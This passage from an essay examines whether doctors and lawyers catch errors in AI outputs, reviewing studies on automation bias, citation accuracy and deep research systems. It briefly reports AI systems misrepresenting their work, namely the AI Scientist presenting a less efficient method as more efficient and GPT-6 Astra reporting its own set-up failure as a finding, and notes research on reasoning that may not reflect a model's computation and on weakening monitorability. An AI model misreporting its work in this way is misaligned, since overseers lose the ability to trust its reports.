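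Another method is to insert an error into the written reasoning and check whether it affects what the model writes next. If it doesn't, the reasoning may have little influence on the answer. *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026) used this method and found that the causal role of the written reasoning depends on the task's difficulty. A developer therefore can't test a model's faithfulness on easy questions and assume that the result will hold for hard ones. Monitors that watch AI systems for misbehaviour typically read this written reasoning too. The UK's AI Security Institute reported in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) that several properties that make AI systems possible to monitor are weakening.

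Researchers are also trying to examine a model's computation directly. Wang, He and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalising Model's Computation for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness Detection*, translate a model's internal activity into words for each token of its reasoning, and train a second program to detect unfaithful reasoning from the results. Methods like this could eventually give a regulator or developer some access to the computation. They would help a doctor less, because the doctor would have to trust the translation, which is also the output of software.

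A doctor can still check a model's argument against the evidence, and the argument can be sound even if the model did not use it to reach its answer. But this research is a good reason not to treat stated reasoning as proof that the model considered what it mentions and nothing else. If a model says it took a patient's kidney function into account, the doctor still has to check that the dose is right for that patient.

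### Keeping a model to questions that a doctor can review

The apixaban program can answer only one question, but a general language model can summarise a drug label and a minute later advise on a cardiac arrest, when nobody has time to review the answer. To qualify for the exemption, a developer would need to restrict the model to suitable questions, and the obvious way to do this is to give it instructions.

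*Large language model non-compliance with FDA guidance for clinical decision support devices* (Weissman, Mankowitz and Kanter, 2024) tested whether that works. An expanded version, *Unregulated large language models produce medical device-like output*, appeared in 2025. The tests used GPT-4 and Llama-3, which are now several generations old, so the results are mainly of historical interest.

The researchers told each model that it was a decision-support tool in a doctor's office and that the FDA had not authorised it as a device, so it could support a professional's judgement but not replace or direct it. It was not to give a specific diagnosis or treatment, especially in an emergency. In scenarios from cardiology, family medicine, immunology, neurology and psychiatry, they asked first about preventive care and then about an emergency: a cardiac arrest, sepsis, a severe allergic reaction,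 a stroke or an opioid overdose. Finally, they pleaded with the model, writing that they were "just an intern" and did not know what to do. They ran every scenario five times, which gave 25 responses per model to each kind of request.

In the expanded version, the researchers also gave the models 48 examples of device and non-device advice, copied from the FDA's guidance, and then repeated the test. The table shows the share of responses that contained device-like advice, such as a specific diagnosis or treatment for the emergency.

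| Request | Model | Instructions only | With 48 examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emergency | GPT-4 | 100% | 100% |
| Emergency | Llama-3 | 52% | 52% |
| Plea from an "intern" | GPT-4 | 80% | 68% |
| Plea from an "intern" | Llama-3 | 36% | 76% |

None of the final responses on preventive care was device-like, although Llama-3 began to give such advice in four cases before replacing it with a refusal. The instructions therefore seemed to work when little was at stake, but failed in the emergencies, where the exemption does not apply. The examples did not help in the emergencies, and Llama-3 gave device-like advice about twice as often with the plea. With only 25 responses in each group, the exact percentages are uncertain, but GPT-4's failure in every emergency is unlikely to be due to chance.

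The experiment tested whether the models would stay within a legal category. Its main instructions did not ask for sources or reasons, so it did not test whether the models could show the basis of their advice. The legal category has since changed. Under the 2026 guidance, the FDA would probably tolerate some specific recommendations that it counted as device functions in 2024, if the decision is not urgent. Advice on a cardiac arrest or a stroke would still make the software a device.

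No one seems to have published a repeat of the experiment with current models, which probably follow instructions better. A developer could also add a separate filter to block questions about emergencies, but Weissman and colleagues did not test one. They judged all of the models' suggestions clinically appropriate, and some of the device-like advice was what any bystander should do, such as giving naloxone to someone who has overdosed on opioids. A filter that blocked this advice would help the developer qualify for the exemption, but it could leave the person who asked without help they needed.

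## Do people who can check an output catch its errors?

A doctor who could check a dose against the label in a minute may not do so, or may check and still miss a mistake. In experiments with planted errors, people who had what they needed to check an AI system's advice often missed many of the errors. The share missed ranged from roughly a tenth, among people identifying aircraft with a guide available, to about four-fifths, among inexperienced radiologists reading mammograms.

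### Doctors who receive wrong advice

In the summer of 2025, Qazi and colleagues ran a randomised trial with 44 doctors in Pakistan, which they describe in *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*. All had completed a 20-hour AI course that covered how to evaluate a language model's output critically. Each had 75 minutes to diagnose six fictional patients, using ordinary reference sources and, if they wished, advice from ChatGPT-4o. For half of the doctors, the researchers had deliberately put errors into the advice on three of the patients.

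The doctors offered sound advice scored 84.9% for diagnostic reasoning, and those offered flawed advice scored 73.3%. After adjustment, the difference was 14 percentage points (95% confidence interval 8.3 to 19.7). The preferred diagnosis was right in 90.5% of cases in the first group and 76.1% in the second. About 70% of participants in both groups consulted ChatGPT, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*.

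These doctors had better conditions for checking than many do at work, with relevant training, about twelve minutes per patient and access to other sources. But the trial had no group without AI, so part of the gap may come from the second group missing good advice rather than getting bad advice. The average may also understate the effect. If the scores cover all six patients and the whole loss came from the three with flawed advice, the doctors scored about 28 points lower on those three.

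In *Clinicians’ Trust in AI-Based Clinical Recommendations Across Controlled Primary Care–Style Clinical Vignettes*, Choudhury, Shahsavar and Gurses (2026) gave 21 short cases to 68 health professionals, 59 of them nurses. Each case came with an AI recommendation, and 11 of the recommendations were wrong. Participants rejected 16% of the correct recommendations and accepted 50% of the wrong ones, even though they reported less trust in the wrong ones. They learned after each case whether the recommendation had been right, so they soon had reason to be suspicious. Some participants may have lacked the competence to check, because the researchers did not verify credentials and nurses may have less practice at diagnosis than doctors.

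A doctor who makes the same mistake as the software may not have copied it. In *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* (Cusacovich, Pinilla and Garcia Castro, 2026), 13 family doctors in Spain carried out 260 simulated consultations, some with an AI assistant's suggestions on the screen. When the assistant's main suggestion was wrong, doctors who could see it gave the same wrong diagnosis in 55.8% of cases. Doctors who couldn't see it still gave that diagnosis in 38.8% of cases, because the researchers had chosen patients who were hard to diagnose. The 17-point difference was not statistically significant. Overall, the assistant raised the share of consultations in which the doctor's top three diagnoses included the right one from 62.3% to 74.6%. One of the study's affiliations is the company that makes the assistant.

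This overlap is a problem for any rule that relies on the user's check. If a patient's symptoms mislead both the doctor and the software, the doctor will probably approve the software's error after an honest review.

Users can also benefit from a system without being good at catching its errors. In *Deep Learning–Assisted Diagnosis of Middle Ear Diseases in Otoendoscopy*, clinicians made 1,300 assessments of ear images, first alone and then with an AI recommendation. With the AI, they corrected 384 of their errors and changed 46 correct diagnoses to wrong ones. When they rejected its recommendation, their final diagnosis was right 32% of the time. *AI Consilium* (2026) describes three randomised trials in which doctors working with a language model did not reliably do better than the model alone. The benefit in such cases comes mostly from the system's accuracy, which a regulator can test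 before release.

Older experiments with medical images found larger effects. In a study by Dratsch and colleagues, summarised in *Augmentation or erosion?*, 27 radiologists rated how suspicious 50 mammograms looked, with suggestions that they believed came from a new AI product but that the researchers had scripted. The first ten suggestions were correct, to establish trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Inexperienced radiologists rated 79.7% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 19.8% when it was wrong. For very experienced radiologists, the figures were 82.3% and 45.5%. All of them could check the suggestions against the mammograms.

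Detection seems to have been better in one case from ordinary practice. *Black Box Warning* cites a study of electrocardiograms (heart traces) that a machine had wrongly labelled as showing an irregular heartbeat. The traces are short, and doctors learn to read them during their training. Clinicians caught roughly three-quarters of the errors, but 10% of the mistaken readings led to unnecessary drugs.

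### Whether an explanation helps

If people miss errors because they can't see how the system reached its answer, explanations should help. Jabbour and colleagues tested this in a randomised study (JAMA, 2023). They asked 457 hospital clinicians in the United States to diagnose patients with acute respiratory failure from written cases and chest X-rays. Without AI, the clinicians were right 73% of the time. A standard AI model raised their accuracy by 2.9 percentage points, or by 4.4 if it also showed a heat map of the X-ray areas that had influenced it.

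Some clinicians' cases came with advice from a deliberately biased model, which might, for example, diagnose pneumonia in anyone aged 80 or over. This advice lowered the clinicians' accuracy by 11.3 points without a heat map and 9.1 points with one. The heat maps should have helped clinicians notice the bias, because they highlighted parts of the image unrelated to the diagnosis. But the 2.3-point improvement was small enough to be due to chance.

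Fok and Weld would expect this result because they argue that an explanation improves a decision only if it makes the answer easier to verify. A doctor may see from a heat map that the model relied on the wrong part of the image, but must then diagnose the patient from scratch.

A later experiment supports their view. In *To Believe or Not To Believe*, Irons, Cooper and colleagues (2026) asked people to judge answers that an AI system had supposedly extracted from articles about threatened animals. About 30% of the answers were wrong. One group had the full article, another had the three most relevant paragraphs, and a third had a language model's explanation of why the answer was right. People given the paragraphs were faster than those given the full article and about as accurate. People given the explanations were also faster, but they accepted more answers and caught fewer errors.

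The researchers had instructed the model to justify each answer, correct or not. It sometimes refused and pointed out the mistake, but otherwise it argued for the wrong answer. A commercial product that explains its own answers could easily defend its errors too.

The 2024 study *Explainable AI improves task performance in human-AI collaboration* looks like a counterexample to Fok and Weld's claim. In it, workers who inspected products at a Siemens factory were more accurate overall and found a larger share of defects with an AI system that explained its results than with one that did not. The explanations were heat maps, as in Jabbour's study. In a medical experiment, the heat maps improved overall accuracy but did not significantly increase the share of diseases that people detected.

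Fok and Weld could reply that a heat map over a scratch shows the worker where to look, and that anyone can recognise a scratch once they see it. That is a fair answer, but if every explanation that works is said to ease verification, no result could disprove the theory. Researchers therefore need to measure ease of verification separately. *Justified or Just Convincing?* (2026) proposes such a measure, based on whether a justification helps people tell correct answers from incorrect ones.

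### When checking is worth the effort

People may also accept errors because checking takes more effort than they think it is worth. Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022), in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, argue that users weigh the effort of engaging with a task against the ease of accepting the AI's answer. They tested this in five studies with 731 people, who looked for the right exit from a maze with help from a simulated AI that was right 80% of the time. Some participants saw only the AI's answer, while others also saw its path, which ran through a wall whenever the answer was wrong.

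In 10 by 10 mazes, seeing the path made no difference to how often people accepted wrong answers. Vasconcelos and colleagues had predicted this, since solving a small maze takes about as little effort as checking a path through it. In 50 by 50 mazes, where solving is slow but checking a path is still fairly quick, people who saw the path accepted fewer wrong answers. The researchers had also expected a benefit in 25 by 25 mazes but did not find one.

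The researchers then replaced the drawn path with written directions, such as "left, up, right", which made the explanation harder to use. The directions contained the same information but did not reduce the number of wrong answers people accepted. Paying people more for correct answers did reduce it. The result with written directions is probably the most useful for a regulator, because it means two products can disclose the same basis for an answer and leave their users with very different chances of catching an error.

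Research on tasks other than mazes has found similar results. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people labelled data with AI suggestions. They were less likely to correct a wrong suggestion if doing so took extra effort. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of AI in medical education, reports that people defer more to an output the harder it is to corroborate.

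The cost-benefit account also helps explain why people check less as a system improves. Suppose each check takes five minutes and always reveals an error if there is one. If one output in 50 is wrong, a user who checks everything spends about four hours for each error found. If one in 1,000 is wrong, the same user spends more than 80 hours. A busy doctor could reasonably decide that the time is better spent with patients, even though the remaining errors may be serious.

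But effort does not explain every missed error. The radiologists in the mammography study had to look at each image anyway, so ignoring the suggestion would have taken little extra effort. The suggestion seems to have changed what many of them thought they saw. Making sources easier to open would not do much to prevent this kind of error.

### How often people open the sources

In everyday use, people rarely open the sources behind an AI summary. The Pew Research Center tracked the browsing of 900 American adults in March 2025. When a Google search produced an AI summary, they clicked a link inside the summary in 1% of visits. They clicked an ordinary search result in 8% of visits with a summary and 15% of visits without one.

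The figure shows that a visible link is very weak evidence that anyone has read the source. But most of these searches probably had low stakes, and someone who wants to know a film's running time has little reason to verify it, so the figure doesn't show how a doctor would treat advice about chemotherapy.

People open source links more often in experiments, but many still never open one. In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025), 308 American adults used a language model's responses to help them answer difficult factual questions, such as whether lungs or skin contain a higher percentage of water. Each person received links to sources on four of the questions, and 189 of the 308 never opened one. The table shows how often people answered correctly.

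| What the response contained | When the model was right | When the model was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 67.2% | 21.8% |
| Answer and explanation | 78.2% | 17.2% |
| Answer and sources | 73.4% | 31.8% |
| Answer, explanation and sources | 79.9% | 23.1% |

Because each question had two possible answers, the last column is also the detection rate. Sources alone raised it by ten points, but adding an explanation removed most of that gain. This raises a concern about the FDA's approach to independent review, which recommends that developers supply both the sources and an account of the reasoning. But doctors may react differently from members of the public answering trivia questions.

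Even people who opened a source usually answered incorrectly when the model was wrong. They were right 37% of the time, compared with 24% for people who had sources but opened none, although the sources were generally accurate and relevant. This comparison may also overstate the benefit of opening a source, since more careful people may be more likely to do so.

People are much more likely to look at evidence when it is on the same screen. Warren, Shklovski and colleagues (2026), in *Show me the evidence*, asked 208 people to assess an AI system's verdicts on eight claims, half of which it had judged wrongly. Participants could click to reveal two evidence documents beside each verdict. Sixty-four percent opened both documents for every claim, and only three people never opened any. Warren and colleagues contrast this with earlier studies, in which 10% to 28% of people followed links to outside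 sources.

Even so, participants chose to use the AI's verdict in 35.7% of the cases where it was wrong. They also declined to use 26.6% of its correct verdicts, which was usually safe in this experiment because the alternative was to do more research. Explanations again reduced checking. Among people who saw no explanation, 83% opened all the evidence, compared with 55% to 57% of those who saw one.

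Nobody seems to have published comparable figures for clinicians who use AI summaries at work, though vendors could probably get them from their logs. Clicks on sources would not show whether a doctor had understood a study, but a product whose sources almost nobody opens would be a poor candidate for an exemption that relies on users checking its output.

### Fabricated legal citations

Court filings are a harder test of the idea that people who can check will catch errors. Language models sometimes invent court cases, and a lawyer can check whether a case exists by searching a legal database, which takes about a minute. Lawyers are trained to do this, and a judge may fine them if they don't. All four conditions for verification therefore seem to hold, at least when the lawyer has enough time before the deadline.

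Lawyers and others still file court documents that cite cases invented by AI. Damien Charlotin, a legal researcher, keeps a public database of court decisions about filings that contained AI-fabricated material. It listed more than 700 decisions by the end of 2025, up from about 120 that May. Many of these filings came from people representing themselves, who may not know how to look up a case, so only the lawyers' filings are evidence of whether experts catch such errors.

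A clear example is *Noland v. Land of the Free*, which the California Court of Appeal decided in September 2025. Of the 23 case quotations in the appellant's opening brief, 21 were fabricated. The lawyer had written a draft, asked ChatGPT to improve it and run the result through other AI tools to look for errors, but had not read the cases as quoted in the final version. The court fined the lawyer $10,000 and held that lawyers must personally read and verify every citation they file.

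The opposing lawyers had an even better reason to look for mistakes, since exposing a fake case in the other side's brief would help their own. But they did not report the fabrications to the court, and seem to have learned of them only when the court raised them. This was part of the reason the court declined to award them their costs. Two sets of professionals therefore missed errors that either could have found with a simple search.

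These cases cannot give a detection rate, because nobody knows how many fabricated citations lawyers delete before filing. Suppose that 700 filings with invented cases got through. People would have caught 99.3% of such filings if language models had put invented cases into 100,000 drafts, but only 65% if the number was 2,000. The database also leaves out any fabrications that courts have missed. The cases do show that people miss some errors even when checks are easy, users are trained and fines are a threat.

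### Green's objection to human oversight

If checking is this unreliable, a rule that depends on it may do harm by making a poor system look safe. Ben Green made this argument in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), after reviewing 41 policies on how officials should supervise algorithms. Some restricted decisions made without a person, others stressed that officials could overrule the algorithm, and others required the human's role to be "meaningful".

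Green argues that people can't do what these policies expect of them, and that the policies therefore legitimise flawed tools. An agency can answer complaints that an algorithm is inaccurate or unfair by pointing to the official who reviews its results. If something goes wrong, the official may take the blame, while the agency that bought the algorithm and the company that built it avoid responsibility.

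Green wrote about government, but the argument also applies to the US exemption for medical software. A developer can argue that the FDA need not examine its product because doctors can review the recommendations. The developer does not have to show that doctors catch the software's errors, so the exemption would still apply if they caught none.

One reply is that detection rates can change, so a regulator could require training, better design or lighter workloads instead of giving up on human checks. Some evidence supports this. In a second trial, *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2026) gave 72 doctors with AI training six cases and optional advice from ChatGPT-5.1. The advice again contained serious errors in three cases. Half of the doctors also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on a benchmark, plus a score and a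 red, amber or green light for the advice on each case.

The doctors who saw these warning lights scored 7.6 points higher (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9), a useful improvement, though the true effect could be small. The lights came from the average judgement of three other language models, so the trial partly tested AI-assisted checking rather than doctors' unaided ability to find errors.

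A simple warning may also help. In *Warning people about the risk of AI error mitigates human acquisition of AI bias*, 93% of people who were told about the system's errors later said they had noticed some, compared with 81.6% of people who were not told. But the two groups gave similar estimates of how often the system was wrong, and noticing that a system sometimes errs is much easier than identifying which outputs are wrong.

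The evidence on training is mixed. Doctors in Qazi's first trial were still influenced by bad advice after a 20-hour course, and the trial had no untrained group, so we can't tell how much the course helped. Experience in the task may matter more. It helped the radiologists reading mammograms, and *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates*, a simulation of decisions in breast imaging, found much less automation bias among more senior trainees. That study included only 20 trainees, so the size of the effect is uncertain.

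The best results come from a military experiment. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) compared 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, with 702 members of the public of similar age and education. Each person had a few seconds to decide whether an aircraft was friendly or hostile by comparing its wings and tail with a guide. They then saw a suggestion from a human analyst or an AI system and could change their answer.

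In the easier rounds, where people could confirm the answer by looking, members of the public switched to a wrong answer on the AI's advice in 9% of trials and cadets in 3.9%. These percentages appear to be out of all trials, including the roughly half in which the AI was right. If so, the rates would be roughly 18% and 8% of the trials in which the AI was wrong. The rates leave out people who had already made the same mistake before they saw the AI's suggestion.

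Kahn and colleagues think the cadets' training may explain their advantage, but they do not claim to have proved it. The cadets were also much better at the task in the practice rounds, answering 77% correctly against 52% for the public. Having to commit to an answer before seeing the advice may have helped both groups. Colorado similarly suggests that a business could prove independence by having the decision-maker record a judgement first. But the check in this experiment took seconds, and a doctor could hardly form an independent view of several dozen cancer studies before opening a report on them.

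Designs that force people to think can also make them reject good advice. Vasconcelos and colleagues describe an earlier study in which users faced obstacles such as a delay before they saw the AI's explanation. The users accepted fewer wrong suggestions but also fewer right ones. They disliked the designs that helped them most, so a hospital might find it hard to keep such a feature switched on.

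The case for limiting workloads is the most intuitive but has the least experimental support, because researchers have not established how much extra time helps. *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), a study of AI advice in pathology, calls the evidence on time pressure and automation bias ambiguous and suggests the effect may depend on the task.

This evidence counts against Green's first claim in its strongest form, since people do catch some errors and better design can help them catch more. It is weaker evidence against the second claim, because detection rates in the medical studies that measured them directly were about 75% for the heart traces and 50% for the mostly nurse-read cases. Both are well below the 90% that the car safety standard ISO 26262 requires before a failure counts as normally controllable.

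Green proposes that agencies should have to justify using an algorithm and produce evidence, which the public could examine, that any human oversight they rely on works. Developers of medical software could meet a similar requirement with a trial like Qazi's second one, which needed only 72 doctors with six cases each. The trial would have to use the product's real explanations and sources, and the kinds of errors it makes in practice, because a doctor who can spot a planted mistake in a short case may still miss a subtle one in a patient's full record.

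## What happens to checking as outputs grow longer and more synthesised?

Most of the experiments on catching errors used short outputs, such as one diagnosis or a verdict on one claim. The cancer report in the first section is more like the output of a "deep research" system, which uses a language model to search the web and write a long report with citations. *DeepTRACE* (Narayanan Venkit, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) put 303 questions to nine AI search and research tools. GPT-5's deep research mode averaged about 142 statements per answer. A doctor who reliably catches errors in a one-line drug warning may do much worse with 142 statements, partly because there are more to check and partly because some of the worst errors don't appear in any single statement.

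### More claims to check

If each claim in an output has a 1% chance of being wrong and the reader catches 80% of errors, the reader misses errors in 0.2% of claims. An output with *n* claims then has a 1 − 0.998ⁿ chance of containing at least one missed error. If the reader catches only 30% of errors, the chance is 1 − 0.993ⁿ.

| Claims in the output | Chance of an uncaught error if the reader catches 80% | Chance if the reader catches 30% |
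|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1% | 3% |
| 50 | 10% | 30% |
| 200 | 33% | 75% |

Going from 5 claims to 200 raises the chance of an uncaught error from 1% to 33%, even if the reader stays just as careful. To bring that chance back to 1%, the reader would have to catch 99.5% of errors, or the system would have to get only one claim in 4,000 wrong. These rates are invented, but a reader's care probably declines over a long report, which would move the result towards the last column.

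At the same error rate, 40 short answers with five claims each contain as many errors as one report with 200 claims, and length doesn't make any single claim more dangerous. But the reader of a report usually makes one decision from it, and that decision may depend on many of its claims at once.

A recommendation rarely depends on all 200 claims, though. If it depends on only 10, the chance that one of those 10 is an uncaught error is about 2%. A doctor who knew which 10 mattered could check them thoroughly and ignore the rest. But the doctor often has to understand the whole argument to find out which 10 those are.

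The formula also assumes that one wrong claim doesn't make another more likely, and that missing one error doesn't make the reader more likely to miss the next. Neither assumption is realistic. A system that misreads a trial may repeat the mistake wherever it uses that trial. Suppose the average is still two errors per report, but 95 reports in 100 contain none and the other five contain 40 each. If the reader has an independent 80% chance of catching each error, about 5% of reports are left with an uncaught error, instead of 33%, but each of those has about eight.

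The reader's misses can also be linked, because a doctor who trusts the misread trial may accept everything that follows from it. If the doctor notices the whole cluster 80% of the time and otherwise misses all of it, 1% of reports get through with all 40 errors. Uncaught errors average 0.4 per report in every one of these cases, so a regulator who knew only the average detection rate could not tell whether users were facing frequent small mistakes or an occasional report that was wrong throughout.

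### Thirty-three citations per answer

OpenEvidence is an AI tool that answers doctors' clinical questions and cites its sources. According to the systematic review *OpenEvidence Clinical Question-Answering Platform*, the company reports that over 40% of US physicians consult it daily. For *Reference quality of OpenEvidence across five medical specialties*, Lotan, Omar and colleagues (2026) gave it 150 prompts and examined all 4,979 citations in its answers. They confirmed no fabricated citations but found attribution errors in three abstracts.

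This is a great improvement on the invented references of earlier chatbots. But there are about 33 citations per answer, so a doctor who spent two minutes on each would need over an hour to check one answer. Two minutes is enough to find a sentence in a paper but not to judge how well the researchers ran a trial.

Lotan and colleagues tested whether the references exist and what kind of sources they are, not whether they support the tool's claims. *When fluency outpaces provenance* distinguishes between whether a source exists, whether it supports the specific claim, and whether it is adequate for what the user plans to do. A list of references often establishes only that the sources exist. The systematic review of 11 OpenEvidence studies found that the tool avoided fabricated citations but sometimes misinterpreted sources it cited accurately. It performed best on questions that a guideline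 settles and less consistently on complex cases.

A long list of genuine references may also discourage checking. In *Exploring the Role of Large Language Models in Primary Care*, an interview study in the United States and the Netherlands, doctors said they checked AI output by rereading it, asking the model further questions, and relying on their own knowledge and gut feeling. Some also looked at how reliable the cited sources were, which gave them a sense of security. This can reveal a disreputable journal, but it doesn't show whether the output represents the cited paper accurately.

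### Whether the citations support the claims

In 2023, Liu, Zhang and Liang had people rate whether AI search engines' citations supported the engines' statements, and found that the citations were often inaccurate. SourceCheckup, a 2025 study by Wu and colleagues, automated a similar test for medical answers. *Can Large Language Models Review the Scientific Literature?* (2026) reports that in this study, the cited sources did not fully support between 50% and 90% of responses from seven models. About 30% of individual statements from GPT-4o with web search lacked support.

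Longer responses are also less likely to have support for every statement. If each statement independently has a 30% chance of lacking support, only 17% of responses with five statements will be fully supported.

GPT-4o is an old model, but longer reports had problems too. Narayanan Venkit and colleagues found in August 2025 that between 40% and 80% of citations were accurate, depending on the tool. GPT-5's deep research mode did best on most measures, but 12.5% of its relevant statements, or about 15 per answer, had no support in any of its listed sources. For Perplexity's deep research mode, the figure was 97.5%. The researchers used an AI judge that agreed only moderately with human raters, so these percentages are approximate.

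Audits from 2026 have found that links are now very reliable, but the linked sources still don't reliably support the claims. In *OpenBioRQ*, Jeong (2026) examined 4,863 citations that AI agents gave when answering unsolved biomedical questions. Over 99% led to a real paper. An AI judge rated the paper as fully supporting the claim in 37.4% of cases, partly supporting it in 46.7% and not supporting it in 15.9%. A second judge, from a different model family, put the unsupported share at 10.6%. The agents ran on open-weight models, which tend to lag behind the best commercial ones.

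One of Jeong's agents wrote that a Covid-19 vaccine remained about 91% effective against symptomatic disease, and cited an eye study that never mentions a vaccine. The figure was roughly correct. Unsupported claims can be true, so these audits do not measure how often reports are wrong. But a reader who opens the eye study learns only that the citation is bad, and still has to check the claim without help from the report.

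In *Cited but Not Verified*, Onweller, Lumer and colleagues (2026) at the consultancy PwC tested 14 models on research questions from two existing benchmarks. At least 94% of the leading commercial models' links worked, and more than 80% led to a page on the right topic. But the cited page supported the facts only 39% to 77% of the time, depending on the model. The researchers also varied how many times two of the models could search or use other tools before writing. The table shows how often the cited page supported the facts.

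| Maximum tool calls | GPT-5.4 | Claude Opus 4.6 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 78.6% | 80.0% |
| 10 | 45.9% | 74.4% |
| 50 | 38.0% | 61.2% |
| 150 | 16.7% | 57.9% |

The links kept working and stayed relevant at every depth, so a reader who only glanced at the sources would have seen no decline. Onweller and colleagues think the models have trouble combining so much information accurately. A deeper search may also lead a model to write more detailed claims, which any single page is less likely to support in full. The exact figures may be unreliable, because an AI judge produced them and the researchers do not report how many citations each figure covers. But GPT-5.4's decline is so large that the method probably doesn't explain all of it. Anthropic and OpenAI have since released newer models.

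*Can Large Language Models Review the Scientific Literature?* describes work by van Dort and Heuss, who examined the internals of a model that retrieves documents before answering. They found that the model's decision to attach a citation was separable from whether the statement came from the cited passage, so a citation can look right without being the source of the claim.

### Conclusions that no single source states

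Even if every citation supports its sentence, the conclusion may not appear in any source the reader can look up. Suppose the cancer report concludes that drug A is better than drug B for this patient, citing one trial that compares A with a placebo and another that compares B with a placebo. A doctor can confirm both trial results in a few minutes, but neither paper compares the two drugs. To check the conclusion, the doctor has to decide whether the trials enrolled similar patients, used comparable doses and measured the same outcome. If the patients in the trial of A were ten years younger, A may only seem better.

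AI systems also seem to make many more mistakes when they combine sources. In *Who is the Agent to Blame?*, Hirsch, Wan and colleagues (2026) examined three leading open-source deep research systems, each of which divides the work between several AI agents. In Nvidia's AI-Q, the same agent copies extracts from single documents and summarises everything a search returned. The researchers found mistakes in 3.8% of the extracts and 62% of the sampled sentences from the summaries.

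Many of these mistakes were faults in the citations, such as leaving out one of the sources for a sentence. Copying is also easier than writing, but a second system, MS-Agent, shows a similar difference between two writing tasks. Its summaries of single documents had mistakes in 0.9% of sentences, compared with 46.6% in the notes that combined documents.

A comparison between a source and something outside it can be just as hard to check. *Language Models Make New Research Sound Old* (2026) studied how models answer when asked whether a research question has already been investigated. A model may describe an earlier paper as nearly answering the question, but the paper never mentions the question, so no passage in it can confirm the claim. When the researchers supplied the papers, independent checks rejected 26 of 38 such claims. The sample is small, and the true share could be anywhere from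 38% to 100%. In a larger set of these errors, the models usually exaggerated how close the earlier paper came to the question but acknowledged that it was still open, so a reader who checked only the overall answer would have found it correct.

### Omissions

Checking a report's citations won't show a reader what the report left out. *DAYJOB* (2026), Surge AI's test of AI agents on tax work, includes an example. A homeowner called Anna moved out of her flat in August 2024 and wanted to know whether to sell it in October 2026 or January 2027. An agent correctly told her that either date would qualify for a tax break on up to $250,000 of profit, but did not mention that she would stop qualifying around the end of August 2027. If the sale fell through and selling took another eight months, she could lose the tax break.

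Every statement in that answer could pass a check. *Autonomous Research Agents* (2026), a survey of AI systems that do scientific work, points out that automated claim-by-claim fact-checking shares this "recall blind spot". Human readers have it too, unless they already know the rule or look it up independently, which repeats the work they wanted the software to do.

The survival formula leaves out omissions, so it understates the risk. A reader who relies on the text alone may catch almost no omissions, while an expert who knows the field may catch 80% of them. This is a reason to expect the gap between expert and novice users to widen as outputs become more ambitious.

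Longer reports probably leave out less on average, but length doesn't guarantee it. Narayanan Venkit and colleagues' test included 168 questions about public debates, many of them leading, such as why alternative energy cannot replace fossil fuels. GPT-5's deep research mode wrote more than any other tool in the test, yet 55% of its answers gave points on only one side, compared with 95% for Microsoft's Copilot. Leading questions invite one-sided replies, but doctors ask them too, as in the earlier example of suspected gout.

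### Errors that later steps inherit

Deep research systems usually work in stages. One agent finds documents, another takes notes on them, and another writes the report from the notes. If the note-taking agent invents a figure, the writing agent may copy it along with the citation attached to it. Hirsch and colleagues describe a case in which the search agent made up a claim and the next two agents passed it on unchanged, by which point it had a source, a context and a place in the argument.

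An agent can introduce more errors than it inherits from earlier stages. In AI-Q, the agent that assembled the final report introduced about 85% of the report's errors. In MS-Agent, the agent that drafts chapters introduced 47%. But Hirsch and colleagues looked for claims that did not match their sources. Their method would miss a report that accurately answered the wrong question, which can happen when the original plan is wrong.

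*From Fluent to Verifiable* (Rasheed, Banerjee and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from the AI Scientist, an early system that ran machine-learning experiments and wrote papers about them. The goal was to reduce the computing needed to train a model without losing accuracy. The new method improved accuracy but needed more computing. The system's paper nevertheless presented the method as more efficient, with the accuracy figures as its main evidence. A reader could confirm every figure and still accept a conclusion that the results contradict.

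The other example shows why long AI-written code is hard to review. The system's plan was to repeat a test under several settings. After later revisions, the code still ran without failing but effectively tested only one setting, while the paper still described the broader test. To notice the problem, a reviewer would have to compare the finished program with a plan from many versions earlier, because the code alone doesn't show what it was supposed to do. Rasheed and colleagues add that AI reviewers often miss such errors because they work from the same record as the writer. They can confirm that the paper matches that record, but the record already contains the mistake.

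Current models still make this kind of mistake. Epoch AI, a research organisation that studies trends in AI, has been testing whether models can do its staff's jobs. In the October round, six models attempted 11 tasks, ranging from designing graphics to drafting short research articles (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). Staff graded the results by the standard they apply to employees. The best two models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65% of the criteria on average (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026, *We tried to automate Epoch*).

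One task included a small experiment on other AI models. GPT-6 Astra set the limit on their output length too low, so 22% of the runs returned no answer. It then reported these failures as a key finding about the models' abilities. The 22% figure matched the data, so comparing the report with the data would not have exposed the error. Only a reader who checked the set-up and knew what a sensible limit was could tell that the finding was false.

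Epoch repeated the test with newer models in November. Hong (2026) reports in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that none of the six models met the employee standard on any task. GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65% and Claude Fable 5.2 averaged 82%. On research tasks, the models relied on their first attempts and struggled to identify the most important findings. Two Claude models did match a contractor at analysing a data centre.

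The test measured the quality of the work, not whether users would notice the faults, so it doesn't give a detection rate. But it does give some evidence of the work involved in checking, since Hong and colleagues write that a person still has to evaluate the output and fix each mistake. An average of 82%, though impressive, doesn't show which parts of a particular report belong to the other 18%, so the user may have to review all of it. By contrast, Fable 5.1 usually produces an acceptable simple chart on the first try, so Epoch dropped that task from the test and now partly automates it. A colleague can also judge a chart quickly.

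### Sampling and skimming

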